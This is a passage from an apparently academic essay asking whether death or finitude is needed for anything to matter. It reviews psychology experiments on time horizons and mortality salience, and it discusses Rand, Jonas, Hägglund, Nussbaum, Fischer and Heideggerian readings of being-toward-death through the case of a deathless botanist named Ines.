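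Endings other than death seem to have similar effects. Older adults tend to notice and remember pleasant things more, and unpleasant things less, than younger adults do, which psychologists call the positivity effect. *About time?* (Kennedy and Mather, 2026) cites earlier studies that found a similar pattern in people about to move away and in students near the end of university. The student study compared final-year students with new students, who are younger and have had less time to make friends, so it cannot show that the approach of graduation caused the difference. If it did, people respond to the end of one part of life much as they respond to the end of the whole, which fits Ferrero's view that closing opportunities create scarcity.

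The pandemic was a natural experiment, because it reminded people of every age that they might die. Jiang and Carstensen found in *COVID-19 reduced age differences in social motivation* that younger and older people's social goals differed less than usual. But the pandemic also made it hard to meet anyone new, which could have changed people's goals without any thought of death.

### Mixed results

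Carstensen has acknowledged evidence against parts of the theory. In *Revisiting the Role of Perceived Time Horizons in Socioemotional Selectivity Theory*, Chu and Carstensen (2022) mention several studies in which people who saw their future as limited did not have better emotional well-being or a stronger positivity effect, and in some studies they felt worse.

Part of the trouble may be how researchers measure people's sense of the future. *Hour Glass Half Full or Half Empty?*, a survey of 3,933 American adults aged 18 to 93, found that answers to the usual questionnaire fit two factors, limited time and future opportunities, better than a single one. In the short version that Kennedy and Mather used, people rate how far they agree that their future seems infinite and that they could do anything they want in it. A deathless botanist whose mosses were dying out might agree with the first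 statement and reject the second. A study that adds the two answers together cannot show whether people respond to having less time or fewer opportunities.

Experiments that manipulate people's sense of time avoid some of these problems, but their results conflict. *Limited time horizons lead to the positivity effect in attention* (2024), by Zsoldos and Hot, measured how quickly people responded to a probe that appeared half a second after emotional images. Younger adults led to see their time as limited attended more to positive images and less to negative ones, as older adults did, while younger adults in a control group did not. However, the change in attention did not make their emotions more positive.

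Kennedy and Mather ran three experiments on younger adults, with 236, 431 and 259 participants. In the first, some wrote about their goals and spending as though they would live to 120, some as though they had six more months in good health, and a control group answered questions unrelated to the future. All the participants then watched rapid streams of seventeen images, each shown for a tenth of a second, and had to say which way one landscape was rotated. People often miss the landscape if an emotional image appears just before it. Kennedy and Mather expected people who had imagined having six months left to be distracted more by pleasant images and less by unpleasant ones. They did not find this pattern, known as the positivity effect, in any of the three experiments, although older adults do show it on this task.

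The third experiment added a memory test. After imagining each of the two futures, participants saw seven pleasant and seven unpleasant images and described as many as they could remember. In 2016 Barber and colleagues had found that younger adults who imagined a limited future remembered relatively more pleasant images. Kennedy and Mather found no overall difference between the two futures. Participants who imagined the six months first even showed the opposite of the 2016 pattern, remembering fewer pleasant images than unpleasant ones after imagining that they would soon die.

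These experiments are large, and they count against the idea that a few minutes of imagining a short future reliably changes what young people notice and remember. They are weaker evidence about choice, because nobody had to decide how to spend an afternoon. Kennedy and Mather also doubt that the writing task worked as they intended. Students of about twenty may have been too upset by the thought of dying in six months to think about anything else. Several participants who imagined living to 120 also wrote that they would spend the time with loved ones, which is what the theory predicts for people with little time left.

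### Death and the scarcity of life

King, Hicks and Abdelkhalik's *Death, Life, Scarcity, and Value* (2009) tested the link between finitude and value more directly. People tend to judge scarce things valuable and valuable things scarce. King and colleagues proposed that people think of death as the scarcity of life. If so, reminders of death should make life seem better, and praise of life should bring death to mind.

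In their first study, 281 undergraduates searched a word puzzle for words about death, such as "tombstone", or words about pain, such as "headache". They then rated their meaning in life and life satisfaction on four measures, using scales from 1 to 7. Those who had looked for death words gave higher ratings on all four, by between a quarter and a half of a standard deviation. Average life satisfaction, for example, was 5.01 in the death group and 4.46 in the pain group. A further 89 people did the same puzzles and then rated products such as toasters, and the death words made no difference to their ratings.

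The other two studies tested the reverse effect, whether valuing life more brings death to mind. King and colleagues approached 86 adults in public places in Columbia, Missouri. Some read that the organs of a human body were worth $45 million, some read that its chemicals were worth $4.50, and some read nothing. All of them then completed word fragments, a few of which could form words about death. For example, "coff_ _" could become "coffee" or "coffin". Those who read the high figure produced 2.30 death words on average, against 1.84 for the low figure and 1.70 for no figure. In the third study, 133 students did the same task. Those who had first written about why human life is meaningful produced 2.0 death words, while those who had argued that it is not, or had written nothing, produced 1.2.

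The first study comes closest to supporting Scheffler, since thinking about death apparently made people value their lives more. But judging value by scarcity is a rule of thumb that can mislead. A shopper may want a coat more because it is the last one in the shop, although it would be just as warm if there were fifty. If the students were following the same rule, the reminder of death led them to appreciate life more without giving them any new reason to. Even without that reminder, students in the pain group rated their satisfaction above the middle of the scale. In the second and third studies, King and colleagues changed how valuable life seemed and then measured thoughts of death, so those studies cannot show that scarcity creates value.

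### Reminders of death

King and colleagues offered their account as an alternative to terror management theory, which has inspired several hundred experiments. According to that theory, awareness of death would terrify people if they did not protect themselves by holding on to their culture's values and their self-esteem. Reminding people of death, which psychologists call mortality salience, should therefore make them defend those values more strongly. In a 1994 experiment, Americans who had thought about their own death preferred a pro-American essay writer to an anti-American one more strongly than Americans who had thought about something else did.

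*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) reports a replication of this experiment in 21 American laboratories with more than 2,200 participants. The main aim was to find out whether advice from the original researchers helps a replication succeed. About half of the laboratories followed a procedure that experts on the theory had helped design, and the others worked out their own from the published article. Neither group found the effect. Across all the laboratories, the reminder of death raised the preference for the pro-American writer by 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17.

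Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may appear only in certain political climates. They collected the data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump, and at least one of the original researchers had said they would not run the study at that time.

Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Tom Pyszczynski objected that the project's published plan had required at least 40 participants in each condition at each laboratory. When they excluded the laboratories that fell short, they found a statistically significant effect in the direction the theory predicts.

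Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, reanalysed the data under 45 combinations of rules about whom to include. For each, they compared how well the hypotheses of no effect and of an effect fit the data. The data favoured no effect in all but two cases, and those two favoured an effect by less than two to one. With 2,211 participants included, the data favoured no effect over a uniform positive effect by about ten to one. Under the strictest of the rules that Chatard and his colleagues had used, only 225 participants remained, and the evidence was too weak to support either hypothesis. Chatard's objection may be right about the plan, but these results still don't support the effect.

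Other replications have failed. In *Are we truly special and unique?*, Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues (2019) asked 128 volunteers to rate an essay describing humans as distinct from animals, and those who had answered questions about death liked it no better than the others. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more failures, with 101 people in Norway and 784 in the United States. In *Not so terrifying after all?*, Treger, Benau and Timko (2023) report another set of failures.

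The published literature probably overstates such effects, because journals print positive results more readily than null ones. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) combined 64 results on whether reminders of death make people follow whichever social norm is on their minds. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations, but estimates corrected for selective publication and flexible analysis ranged from −0.36 to 0.15.

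One result that has held up is that writing about one's own death brings death-related words to mind. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Registered Replication Report*, with about 3,400 students at 22 laboratories in eleven countries. The students wrote about either their own death or dental pain, then completed word fragments like "coff_ _", which can become "coffin" or "coffee". Those who had written about death produced 0.17 more death-related words on average. The effect was stronger when students did the task immediately than when they first read an article about a hotel, although many terror management researchers had expected a delay to strengthen it.

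Rife and colleagues suggest that the usual writing exercise may be too weak to make people defend their values. That would explain why it brings death-related words to mind but doesn't change people's opinion of an essay. This weakness also limits what the failures prove. Scheffler's claim concerns people's lifelong knowledge that they will die. The students who wrote about dental pain had that knowledge too, and a few minutes of writing about death adds little to it.

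### From longer lives to endless ones

Even the people who imagined living to 120 were imagining a life that ends, so using these studies to predict how a deathless person would feel means extending the pattern far beyond the data. According to socioemotional selectivity theory, people with an open-ended future put learning first. On the theory's simplest extension, a deathless person would be more curious and less attached to old friends, rather than indifferent. This fits the weak version of Scheffler's claim, that death affects what people value, but doesn't support the strong version, that people need death to value anything.

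If the deathless Ines felt that she had unlimited time, she might become less attached to old friends and prefer the company of visiting experts, which would still be bad for Paul. But Paul has only about ten years, and that might affect her priorities too. Studies of people who were moving away or finishing university suggest that priorities can shift when a relationship or a period of life is ending, even though people's own lives go on. An experiment could separate the effects of one's own limited time from those of a friend's by leading some people to think that their own time is short and others that a close friend's is.

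The strong version would be harder to test. Researchers could ask people to imagine that they will never die, but they would answer with values they had formed as mortals. We might learn something about Ines from their answers, but very little about a god who has always existed.

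## Whether an agent that cannot die has anything to lose

Scheffler claims only that danger and loss get much of their content from death. Other writers go further and hold that nothing could matter to an indestructible agent. If they are right, the deathless Ines has no reason to hurry to Paul's bedside, however scarce her opportunities are, because she has nothing to lose by staying at home.

### Rand's indestructible robot

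Ayn Rand made the claim in *The Virtue of Selfishness* (1964), in a passage quoted by the libertarian writer Stephan Kinsella in *Rand's Immortal Robot and "Values"*. Rand asks her readers to imagine an immortal, indestructible robot. It moves and acts, but nothing can affect, change, damage or destroy it. She concludes that it could not have any values, because it would have "nothing to gain or to lose". Her reasoning seems to be this:

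1. An agent can value something only if it makes a difference to the agent whether it gets it.
2. Every such difference comes down in the end to whether the agent goes on living.
3. Nothing makes any difference to whether the robot goes on existing.
4. So the robot cannot value anything.

The second premise is the doubtful one. A migraine is bad for the person who has it, even though it rarely threatens her life. Rand thought pain was the body's warning that its life is in danger. That may well explain why animals came to feel pain, but it doesn't follow that pain is bad only as a warning. A man with a toothache on the night before his execution has no use for the warning, but he still wants the pain to stop.

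Rand's robot is also a poor test case, because it is invulnerable and unchanging as well as deathless. Suppose we vary these properties separately. A brittle robot might explode at any moment, but until then nothing can hurt it, please it or get in its way. It is hard to say what could be good or bad for this robot, and unless it wants something it has no reason to mind exploding. A sturdy robot will last for ever, but it feels pain when it overheats, and it is trying to build a wall that storms keep knocking down. The storms are plainly bad for this robot. Rand would deny that a deathless robot could really be trying to build anything, but she would need an argument for that, and her example doesn't include one.

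Anderson would doubt that the sturdy robot is possible. He argues that an immortal with a body would have to be invincible, and so cut off from many ethical concerns. Enough damage destroys any ordinary body, but an immortal's body could be damaged forever without being destroyed. If each accident took away half of its remaining strength, its strength would never reach zero. In Greek myth, the goddess Dawn obtained endless life for her lover Tithonus but forgot to ask for endless youth. He grew too old to lift his limbs, and she shut him in a room, where he babbled without end. Even an agent with an invincible body could be lonely, or fail at what it was trying to do.

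Steven Swenson, replying to Kinsella's post, defends Rand by stressing that her robot cannot change. He thinks that people who pursue art or self-esteem want to change their own minds, so an agent that could change neither outwardly nor inwardly would have nothing to pursue. But people care about more than their own states. Fischer (1999), in *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire*, imagines a parent in the United States whose daughter dies in an accident in the Himalayas. Five minutes later the parent dies of a heart attack, having had no chance of hearing the news. Fischer thinks the daughter's death still harmed the parent, at least for those five minutes. If so, an agent can lose something without being changed by the loss. Rand may still be right about her robot, since an agent that could not change could never learn that it had a daughter, but a deathless agent can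 learn and change.

Robert Nozick attacked a later step of Rand's argument in his essay "On the Randian Argument" (1971). Rand argued that each person's own life is her ultimate value because there could be no values without life. Nozick objected that a precondition for something valuable need not be valuable itself. Being cured of cancer is valuable, and only someone with cancer can be cured, but having cancer is not valuable. The same objection applies to anyone who argues that we should be glad to die because our values depend on death. Nozick's reconstruction also shows that the robot example rests on the assumption that rational preferences must be connected with the agent's own injury or welfare. Ines's wish that Paul should not be lonely does not seem to be connected with her own in this way.

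Kinsella prefers a related argument from the economist Ludwig von Mises. Mises held that people act because they are dissatisfied with something. An almighty being could have removed every dissatisfaction at once, so it would never act. This may be a problem for belief in an almighty God, but it doesn't depend on how long God lives. An almighty being that existed for only a week would also have no reason to act, whereas Ines has plenty of reasons because she cannot cure Paul.

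### Jonas on the burden and blessing of mortality

Hans Jonas, a philosopher who had studied under Heidegger, considers how value might depend on death in "The Burden and Blessing of Mortality" (1992). He points out that calling a creature mortal can mean either that it could die at any time or that it must die eventually. He thinks the constant possibility of death is a burden and its eventual necessity is a blessing.

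The burden comes from metabolism. A stone goes on existing by staying as it is, but an organism lasts only by taking in new matter and getting rid of old, and it dies if it stops. Jonas thinks this gives an organism a stake in what happens to it. Sugar is good for a bacterium because the bacterium has to keep itself going, whereas nothing is good for a stone. Animals also feel this stake, as hunger, fear and enjoyment.

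Rand asserts that values depend on the alternative of life or death, and Jonas describes a process that could connect the two. His account fits an ageless agent well, because such an agent could still die, but its implications for the deathless Ines are less clear. If she stopped eating, she would be hungry and weak but would not die. Jonas might say that her hunger had become pointless, like a fire alarm in a building that cannot burn. She would still have a good reason to eat, just as she would have a good reason to silence an alarm that was keeping her awake.

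Jonas shows how a creature can come to have something at stake by needing to survive. A deathless agent that never had to keep itself alive, such as a god, is a harder case, because any interests it has must come from something other than metabolism. To show that such an agent has nothing at stake, Jonas would also have to show that interests can come only from the need to survive.

Jonas thinks mortality is a blessing mainly because it makes room for newcomers, who see the world for the first time and ask questions that older people have stopped asking. He borrows Hannah Arendt's word "natality" for this. He also thinks that nobody could remember an endless life. An immortal would either have to keep clearing out her past, and lose her identity with it, or live among her memories without a real present. The first reason concerns what is good for humanity, and it would count against a society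 making everyone deathless. It does not suggest that the people living in such a society would stop caring about anything, since they might care very much that there were no children.

### Hägglund on caring for what one can lose

In *This Life* (2019), the Swedish philosopher Martin Hägglund argues that caring about something requires believing that one could lose it. Someone who looks after a friend or campaigns to save a forest does so believing that the friend could die or the forest could be cut down. Hägglund calls this commitment secular faith, and thinks that religious people show it too whenever they grieve. He infers that there would be nothing to be concerned about in an eternal life, and that what he does and loves can matter to him only because he understands himself as mortal.

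Hägglund's premise is too strong if it covers every kind of caring. Ines may be glad that Paul had a happy childhood, although nothing can take that away now. Augustine, whom Hägglund discusses at length, wrote that he had loved a mortal friend as though the friend would never die. The friend's death devastated him, so he had clearly cared a great deal without having the possible loss in mind. Hägglund could reply that by caring he means working to keep something going, and that nobody works to keep what is perfectly safe. That is more plausible, but people also work for things they have never had. A chemist looking for a new antibiotic must believe that she could fail to find it, but not that she could lose it.

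Even if we accept the premise, it concerns the thing a person cares about, while the conclusion concerns the person who cares. Early in the book, Hägglund describes the stretch of Baltic coast where he has spent his summers. It moves him partly because he may never see it again, and he also cares about preserving it because it might not last. If he became deathless, only the first feeling would lose its basis. Rising seas could still destroy the coast, and he would then have to live without it for ever. Likewise, the deathless Ines can still lose Paul, because he will die.

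Hägglund needs a reason why the carer must be mortal too. One reason he gives is that two people who did not believe their lives were finite would feel no need to work at their relationship, because they would not fear that it might break down. But couples often break up while both partners are alive. If a deathless couple had a 1% chance of separating each year, they would have less than a 1% chance of still being together after five hundred years. They would have more reason than a mortal couple to work at the relationship, because they would face the risk of separating for much longer.

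Hägglund, like Jonas, also appeals to the way living things maintain themselves. He argues that eating, drinking and sleeping would have no purpose for a being that could not disintegrate. But people often eat because they enjoy it, and going without food, drink or sleep is uncomfortable. His argument is stronger when he says that someone who could not die could never sacrifice her life for something that mattered more to her. The deathless Ines could accept a century of pain to spare Paul, and that might be a greater sacrifice than many people make by dying. But she could not die for him, which is one of the most serious things a mortal can do for another person.

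Much of what Hägglund says about eternal life is true of heaven, where nothing can go wrong and nobody can leave. He may be right that there would be little to care about there, at least in his sense of caring as work. But someone living forever on earth would be safe only from death, and other things could still go wrong.

### Nussbaum on the virtues of the gods

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued in *The Therapy of Desire* (1994) that without mortality people would lose much of what they now value in friendship, love, justice and virtuous action. She drew her evidence from literature, especially from the Greek gods, who are much like human beings except that they cannot die. She predicted "the death of value as we know it", which allows that immortals might value something else.

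In *And All Shall Be Changed*, Bierson examines her argument because it creates a difficulty for Christians. If the virtues matter only because people die, they will matter much less after the resurrection. He thinks that would have absurd results even now, since a believer close to death would have hardly any reason to improve their character.

Nussbaum understands courage as a way of acting and reacting in the face of death. Since the gods do not face death, she argues, their attitude to pain can be at most a pale copy of courage. Bierson replies that a god could still have a courageous character, in that it would have risked its life if it had been mortal. But he thinks the god would have little reason to care about this. Bierson himself is not troubled to hear that he would be bad at hunting with a spear, because he will never have to do it. Courage might still be useful for facing smaller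 risks, such as losing one's reputation, but Bierson thinks it would matter less, as it does to a retired soldier.

A deathless agent still faces some risks at least as great as a mortal's. In an earlier formulation, quoted in First Things' *Moral Luck and the Fragility of the Good Life*, Nussbaum said that courage requires a risk "of death or of serious damage", and deathless agents can suffer serious damage. In the Greek tragedy *Prometheus Bound*, Zeus has chained the god Prometheus to a rock for giving fire to human beings. When the chorus asks whether he is afraid to defy Zeus further, Prometheus asks what he should fear, since he is not fated to die. The chorus answers that Zeus could make him endure something more painful. Death limits how long a tyrant can torture a mortal, but Prometheus has no such protection, so if anything he needs more courage than a mortal would.

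Nussbaum treats moderation as a way of managing appetites that can make people ill and eventually kill them. A deathless drinker could not die of liver disease, but he could spend ten thousand years drunk, miserable and avoided by his friends. Moderation would therefore keep most of its point unless excess did no harm at all. Bierson argues that it would be needed even then, because no pleasure could last for eternity without it. For instance, an immortal who could not stop playing her favourite song would soon ruin it for herself.

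Todd May, following Nussbaum, concludes that friendships between immortals would be less serious because they could sacrifice less for each other. In the Gospel of Luke, a poor widow who gives two small coins gives more than the rich do, because she has so little. Bierson imagines an "infinitillionaire" whose infinite wealth makes financial sacrifice impossible. Ines, who has infinitely many years, is in much the same position with time. But she does not have infinite amounts of everything. If she spends tonight with Paul, she cannot spend it with her sister, and if she gives him a kidney, she has only one left. A gift is also valuable because of what it does for the recipient, and Paul's relief at having company does not depend on how many years Ines has left.

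Nussbaum argues that people take justice so seriously because it distributes things they need to stay alive, such as food. If they did not need these things, distribution would matter less or not at all. She agrees with Aristotle that it is ridiculous to imagine the gods making contracts with one another. Thomas Aquinas, by contrast, thought justice would obviously survive into the next life. Bierson explains the disagreement by distinguishing how a community shares out its goods, which is Nussbaum's subject, from what individuals owe each other, such as keeping their promises.

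Bierson thinks that death makes promises more important too. A mortal can die because someone broke a promise, and a promise is one of the few ways a dying parent can provide for a child. Deathless people would not need promises like the parent's, and they could not murder each other. But in her argument about food, Nussbaum assumes that people who cannot starve to death do not need to eat. Deathless people might still starve without dying, and a famine among them could go on forever. They could also enslave or imprison each other unjustly for centuries, and the victims could not escape by dying, so justice would still seem necessary.

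Nussbaum expects that if children did not need their parents to survive, human relationships would take on the "optional, playful" character that Homer gives to relationships among the gods. Homer's gods do often treat each other's troubles as entertainment, but they are not always playful about their children. The sea goddess Thetis, for example, grieves bitterly for her mortal son Achilles.

### Fischer's criticism and Nussbaum's change of mind

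Fischer replied to Nussbaum in 1999 that the risk of death is only one of the risks that give human values their point. Someone can be brave in the face of terrible pain, disfigurement, separation from the people she loves or financial ruin. Children who could not die would still need their parents to protect them from physical and psychological damage. Deathless people would still need a fair distribution of resources for everyone to have a decent standard of living. Fischer also thinks they would have reason to work at their marriages, because the pain of a failed one could last indefinitely. He admits that an immortal could hope for reconciliation or for happiness with someone else, but she would have to weigh that hope against the prospect of long periods of suffering and many more failures.

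In his most detailed example, a light-hearted one, Fischer argues that philosophers with endless time to write and submit papers could still be proud when a leading journal accepted one. He says acceptance would be at least as hard to get, since more philosophers would be competing, and an immortal could face an unlimited number of rejections. People would probably also raise their standards. He imagines the humiliation of someone whose colleagues point out how long she has lived and how little she has published.

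The example shows that achievement is still possible when what counts as an achievement changes. It is weaker evidence that any particular achievement would keep its importance. An immortal who is certain of eventual acceptance has less at stake in today's submission than a mortal near retirement. But even an immortal can permanently miss some achievements. If Ines discovers a new moss but a rival describes it first, she can never be the first to describe it. Fischer says that it is unclear what to think about the matter, and that the activities and values of immortals might change without becoming unrecognizable.

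Nussbaum later gave up her argument. Ferrero dates her recantation to 1999, the year of Fischer's criticism, and to a 2013 essay. In the announcement of a public lecture in *Chicago's Best Ideas*, she calls her earlier self "Younger Martha" and counts her 1994 argument, along with Williams's, among attempts to reconcile people to short lives, which she now finds flawed. Her view of death has also changed. According to a review of the essay collection *The Metaphysics and Ethics of Death*, she now holds that most deaths are bad for people because they interrupt projects that those people cherish. Someone who holds that view would find it convenient to believe that death makes those projects worth cherishing, which is a reason to be suspicious of that argument.

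She is still not enthusiastic about immortality. She worries that the rich might live for ever by using the poor, that the earth could not support everyone if nobody died, and that people might stop having and raising children. In the lecture she recommends an argument from Lucretius, probably the one that a world with births but no deaths would become too crowded to live in. Fischer had replied to that argument that people might settle in space, which he admitted was science fiction, though no more so than immortality. Her later worries assume that deathless people could treat each other unjustly and miss having children. They are reasons to doubt that endless life would be good, but they make sense only if much would still matter to the people living it.

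Ines, who is deathless but vulnerable, therefore has plenty to lose, though she is spared the losses that only her own death could cause. Ferrero points out that even if everyone were deathless, people could be separated permanently, because their paths might diverge and never meet again.

| What is at stake | What a deathless but vulnerable agent can lose | What it cannot lose |
|---|---|---|
| People | Friends who die, leave, or stop caring about it | Its friends through its own death |
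| Projects | Work that fails, that a rival finishes first, or whose subject disappears | Work that its own death would have cut short |
| Abilities | Sight, strength, memory or freedom, possibly for ever | All experience for good, if that would count as dying |
| Integrity | A clean record, once it has betrayed someone | Its own time to make amends, though the person it wronged may die first |
| Reputation | The respect of others, perhaps for longer than any mortal could | The chance to answer slander, which the dead do not have |
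| Its own life | Everything that makes the life worth living | The life itself, and so it can never give that life up for anyone |

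## Being-toward-death as Dreyfus read it

Hubert Dreyfus and several of his former students came to think that when Martin Heidegger wrote about death in *Being and Time* (1927), he meant something like losing the ability to be anyone in particular. The deathless Ines could perhaps lose this ability, though she can never lose her life. Most readers think Heidegger meant death in the ordinary sense. The existential defence of the third premise, that having something at stake requires a life that can end, works only if this ordinary reading is right.

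### Roles, purposes and possibilities

Heidegger starts from everyday activity. A hammer makes sense because of the nails and wood it goes with, and because people build things and work as carpenters. In his foreword to Carol White's *Time and Death* (2005), Dreyfus explains that a "world" in Heidegger's sense is this whole context of shared equipment, practices and roles. People also make sense of themselves through this context, usually without thinking about it. Ines, for example, understands herself as a botanist by going out with a hand lens and worrying about her labels.

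Thomson (2024), in *Death and Demise in Being and Time*, contrasts people with chairs. A chair simply is a chair, but a person is a teacher only by continuing to prepare classes, meet students and answer their emails. Nobody ever finishes being a teacher or a botanist. Heidegger calls such roles possibilities, by which he means ways of being someone that a person has by acting on them, not events that may or may not happen, like rain tomorrow.

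She could also become unable to act on any possibility. Heidegger defines death as the possibility of "the impossibility of any existence at all". By "existence" he means living with a view of who one is, which is more than being alive. Being-toward-death is how a person lives in relation to the constant possibility of no longer being able to be anyone.

### Perishing, demise and death

Heidegger distinguishes three things that people ordinarily call death. A pear tree perishes when its living processes stop. Human bodies stop working too, but Thomson points out that people don't experience this as a biologist would describe it. A dying woman finds that she can't sit up in bed, and may realise that her life is ending, but she doesn't feel her lungs failing to oxygenate her blood.

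Demise is the event that ends a human life. Thomson understands it as the person's own experience of her world closing for the last time, so someone who stops breathing in a dreamless sleep does not undergo demise. Taylor Carman, in a chapter of *Heidegger, Authenticity and the Self* (McManus, 2015), understands it as the end of a person's life story as a biographer would tell it, from the outside. On both accounts, demise happens only once, at the end of a life.

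Heidegger writes that people take over death, in his sense of the word, as soon as they exist, and that they are dying for as long as they exist. If he meant demise, the event that ends a life, this would be false or trivial. Carman compares that reading to saying that the sun starts to set as soon as it rises. Heidegger also says that people can reach their demise without having died in his sense.

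Heidegger nevertheless gives death features that seem to describe demise. Death is a person's own, because nobody can die for her. If someone died to save Paul, Paul would still have to die his own death. Death is also certain, but its timing is indefinite. Heidegger thinks people avoid facing this by telling themselves the general truth that "one dies", which they take to mean that death happens some day and to someone else. Thomson argues that each feature applies in a different way to the collapse of a person's world, the breakdown of the roles and purposes through which things make sense to her.

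| Feature | If death is demise | If death is world collapse |
|---|---|---|
| One's own | Nobody can die in her place | Nobody else can take up her life for her when her roles fail |
| Certain | Everyone so far has died | She cannot doubt that she still has to be someone |
| Indefinite as to when | It could come on any day | Her roles could fail her even while all seems well |
| Impossible to get past | Nothing comes after it | She can live through it, but what she learns about herself stays true |

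Thomson has the most trouble with the second row. Demise is certain for a mortal because it will happen to her. World collapse may never happen to her, so Thomson has to attribute the certainty to what the collapse would teach her instead of to the collapse itself. The familiar reading explains certainty more naturally, though it makes poor sense of the claim that people are dying all along.

### How facing death makes a choice one's own

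The word translated as "authentic" is *eigentlich*, which contains the German word for "own". Heidegger thinks that most of the time people do what one does. Ines might take Paul in because one looks after one's friends, or stay with her mosses because one finishes what one has started. Either way, she would be adopting a ready-made reason without noticing.

In anxiety, as Heidegger uses the word, such reasons no longer seem compelling. Fear has an object, such as a dog or a diagnosis, whereas anxiety concerns a person's whole way of living. If Ines felt this anxiety, she would see that nothing in her nature makes her a botanist or a carer, and that nothing about her settles which should come first. She would also see that she never chose the upbringing that taught her to value both, and that whichever she chooses, she has to give up the other. Heidegger calls this condition guilt, although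 she has done nothing wrong.

She might flee from this back into doing what one does. Heidegger calls the alternative resoluteness. The resolute person goes back to acting, knowing she has no final justification, and holds herself ready to take back her decision if the situation changes. In an appendix to *Being-in-the-World* (Dreyfus, 1991), Dreyfus and Jane Rubin stress that she need not do anything different. The roles open to her still come from her culture, and Ines may look after Paul exactly as she would have anyway. But she now does it because of what she sees in this situation, and the choice is hers in a way it was not before.

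For Heidegger, people who have never faced death can still care about things. Someone who lives by social norms can desperately want a promotion, and Heidegger uses the word "care" for the structure of every human life, whether or not the person has made it her own. If a deathless agent could not face death, then on his account it could not make its life its own. A defender of the third premise would need a further argument to show that it had nothing at stake.

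One such argument starts from Heidegger's claim that people are beings for whom their own being is an issue. An agent that could not fail at being someone might not have its own being as an issue. The argument then depends on what failing would involve and whether an agent could fail while still alive.

### The familiar reading

On the familiar reading, people fail at being someone by dying in the ordinary sense. Knowing her life will end makes a person ask what it is for and gives her choices urgency. In the foreword to White's book, Dreyfus discusses Michael Zimmerman and Charles Guignon as defenders of views like this. Guignon thinks someone who faces her demise can live her life as a coherent story and take full responsibility for it. His view is close to Scheffler's thought that limited time presses people to shape their lives as wholes, and it has the same consequence for Ines. If she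 knew she was deathless, she could not face her demise, but if she wrongly believed she would die, she could do everything Guignon describes.

Carman objected that people are too involved in their lives to see them as finite stretches with a beginning, a middle and an end. That seems overstated, since people sometimes look at their lives this way, for instance when they make a will. A more serious difficulty is that Heidegger treats the fear of demise as one of the main ways people avoid facing death. If death were demise, someone who lay awake thinking about the end of her life would be facing death rather than avoiding it, unless Heidegger meant only that she was facing it in the wrong way.

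Thomson reports that most scholars still hold some version of the familiar reading. One of them, Piotr Hoffman, told him that no one can stretch the word "death" to cover something people live through. That is a fair complaint about Heidegger's choice of words, but it doesn't settle what Heidegger meant, because he says he is using the words in special senses.

### Dreyfus's first reading

Dreyfus and Rubin explain Heidegger by comparing him with Søren Kierkegaard, who thought that a person gets a meaningful world by committing herself wholly to something she could lose. In their example, a tennis player with such a commitment develops tendonitis and cannot simply take up something else, because she has lost her world and her identity along with her sport. Kierkegaard's knight of faith accepts this risk and still lives joyfully.

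Dreyfus and Rubin read Heidegger as denying that anyone can have a defining identity. The roles a person takes up are public and would exist without her, and she can never make one of them define her. On this reading, "death" is Heidegger's name for this permanent lack. Demise, the event of dying, only illustrates it, since a dying person has no possibilities left. Thinking of death as a future event conceals that she already lacks a defining identity. A person who accepts the lack can still pursue things tenaciously, but she no longer expects them to tell her who she is. Dreyfus and Rubin write that when one project ends, there will always be something else. They imagine an athlete who breaks a leg and feels no grief, because he finds convalescing and winning a championship equally meaningful, or equally meaningless.

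If this is what Heidegger means, being-toward-death does not depend on how long a life lasts. The deathless Ines gets her roles from her culture just as a mortal does, and neither can turn them into a fixed identity. But the athlete is an odd model for someone who has something at stake. If Ines felt about Paul as the athlete does about his leg, she would sit with Paul attentively until he died and then move on without grief. In the same year, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that an ethical learner must feel regret when things turn out badly. The athlete's calm seems to leave little room for such regret.

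Kierkegaard's God is a still more extreme case. Dreyfus and Rubin quote a discourse in which Kierkegaard says that for God nothing is significant and nothing insignificant, and they conclude that God, so described, would be in despair. But Kierkegaard connects God's view of things with God's being unchangeable, so that everything is equally present at once. The example therefore does not show that a deathless being cannot find anything significant. It has the same flaw as Rand's robot, which was unchanging as well as deathless, whereas Ines will live for ever but still lives through one day after another.

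Dreyfus later gave up this reading. In the foreword he accepts Carman's criticism that he had made authentic life too bleak. He had treated people's inability ever to settle who they are as a defect, but only someone who longs for absolute certainty would see it that way. He also came to think that death must have a positive side that he and others had missed.

### Three kinds of world collapse

The foreword distinguishes eight interpretations of death. Thomson (2007), in *On the Advantages and Disadvantages of Reading Heidegger Backwards*, describes them as a series of increasingly satisfying views, ending with the complementary views of White and John Haugeland. Both take death to be the collapse of a world. William Blattner does too, but Dreyfus thinks he comes close and picks out the wrong kind of collapse.

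Blattner takes death to be what happens to a person in an attack of anxiety, such as a severe depressive episode. A depressed woman still has her desk, her friends and her plans, but none of them matters to her more than any other, so she can't act on any of them and, though alive, is unable to be anyone. Facing death, on this reading, means living in readiness for such an attack. Dreyfus objects that such attacks come without warning or reason, and that Blattner never says what a life of readiness would be like. He suggests that it might resemble the life of someone with epilepsy who is resigned to having seizures. Carman adds that such attacks are rare, whereas people are supposed to be dying all the time.

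White describes the collapse as happening to a culture rather than an individual. In Dreyfus's example, the ancient Greeks admired heroes and would have seen a Christian saint as a weak person who let others mistreat him, while medieval Christians would have seen a Greek hero as a proud sinner. When a culture's sense of what is worth doing collapses, some ways of being someone disappear with it, and a few people may find the start of a new one in the culture's neglected practices. White says the rational animal of the Greeks died so that people could become the image of God.

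If White is right, deathless agents are more exposed to death than mortals. Few mortals live long enough to see a whole way of life disappear, but an immortal Greek warrior would have outlived his by many centuries. He could still swing a sword in medieval France, but he would no longer have any way to be a hero. Behrendt's alienated immortal, who watches the things she values vanish, is in a similar but milder position.

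Thomson doubts White's reading of Heidegger. He thinks she reads into *Being and Time* a concern with the history of cultures that Heidegger developed only in the following years. Her view also makes facing death a task for a few exceptional people. White herself writes that telling someone to be authentic makes about as much sense as telling them to be another Plato. Such a view would not help Ines much, because she only has to decide what to do about Paul.

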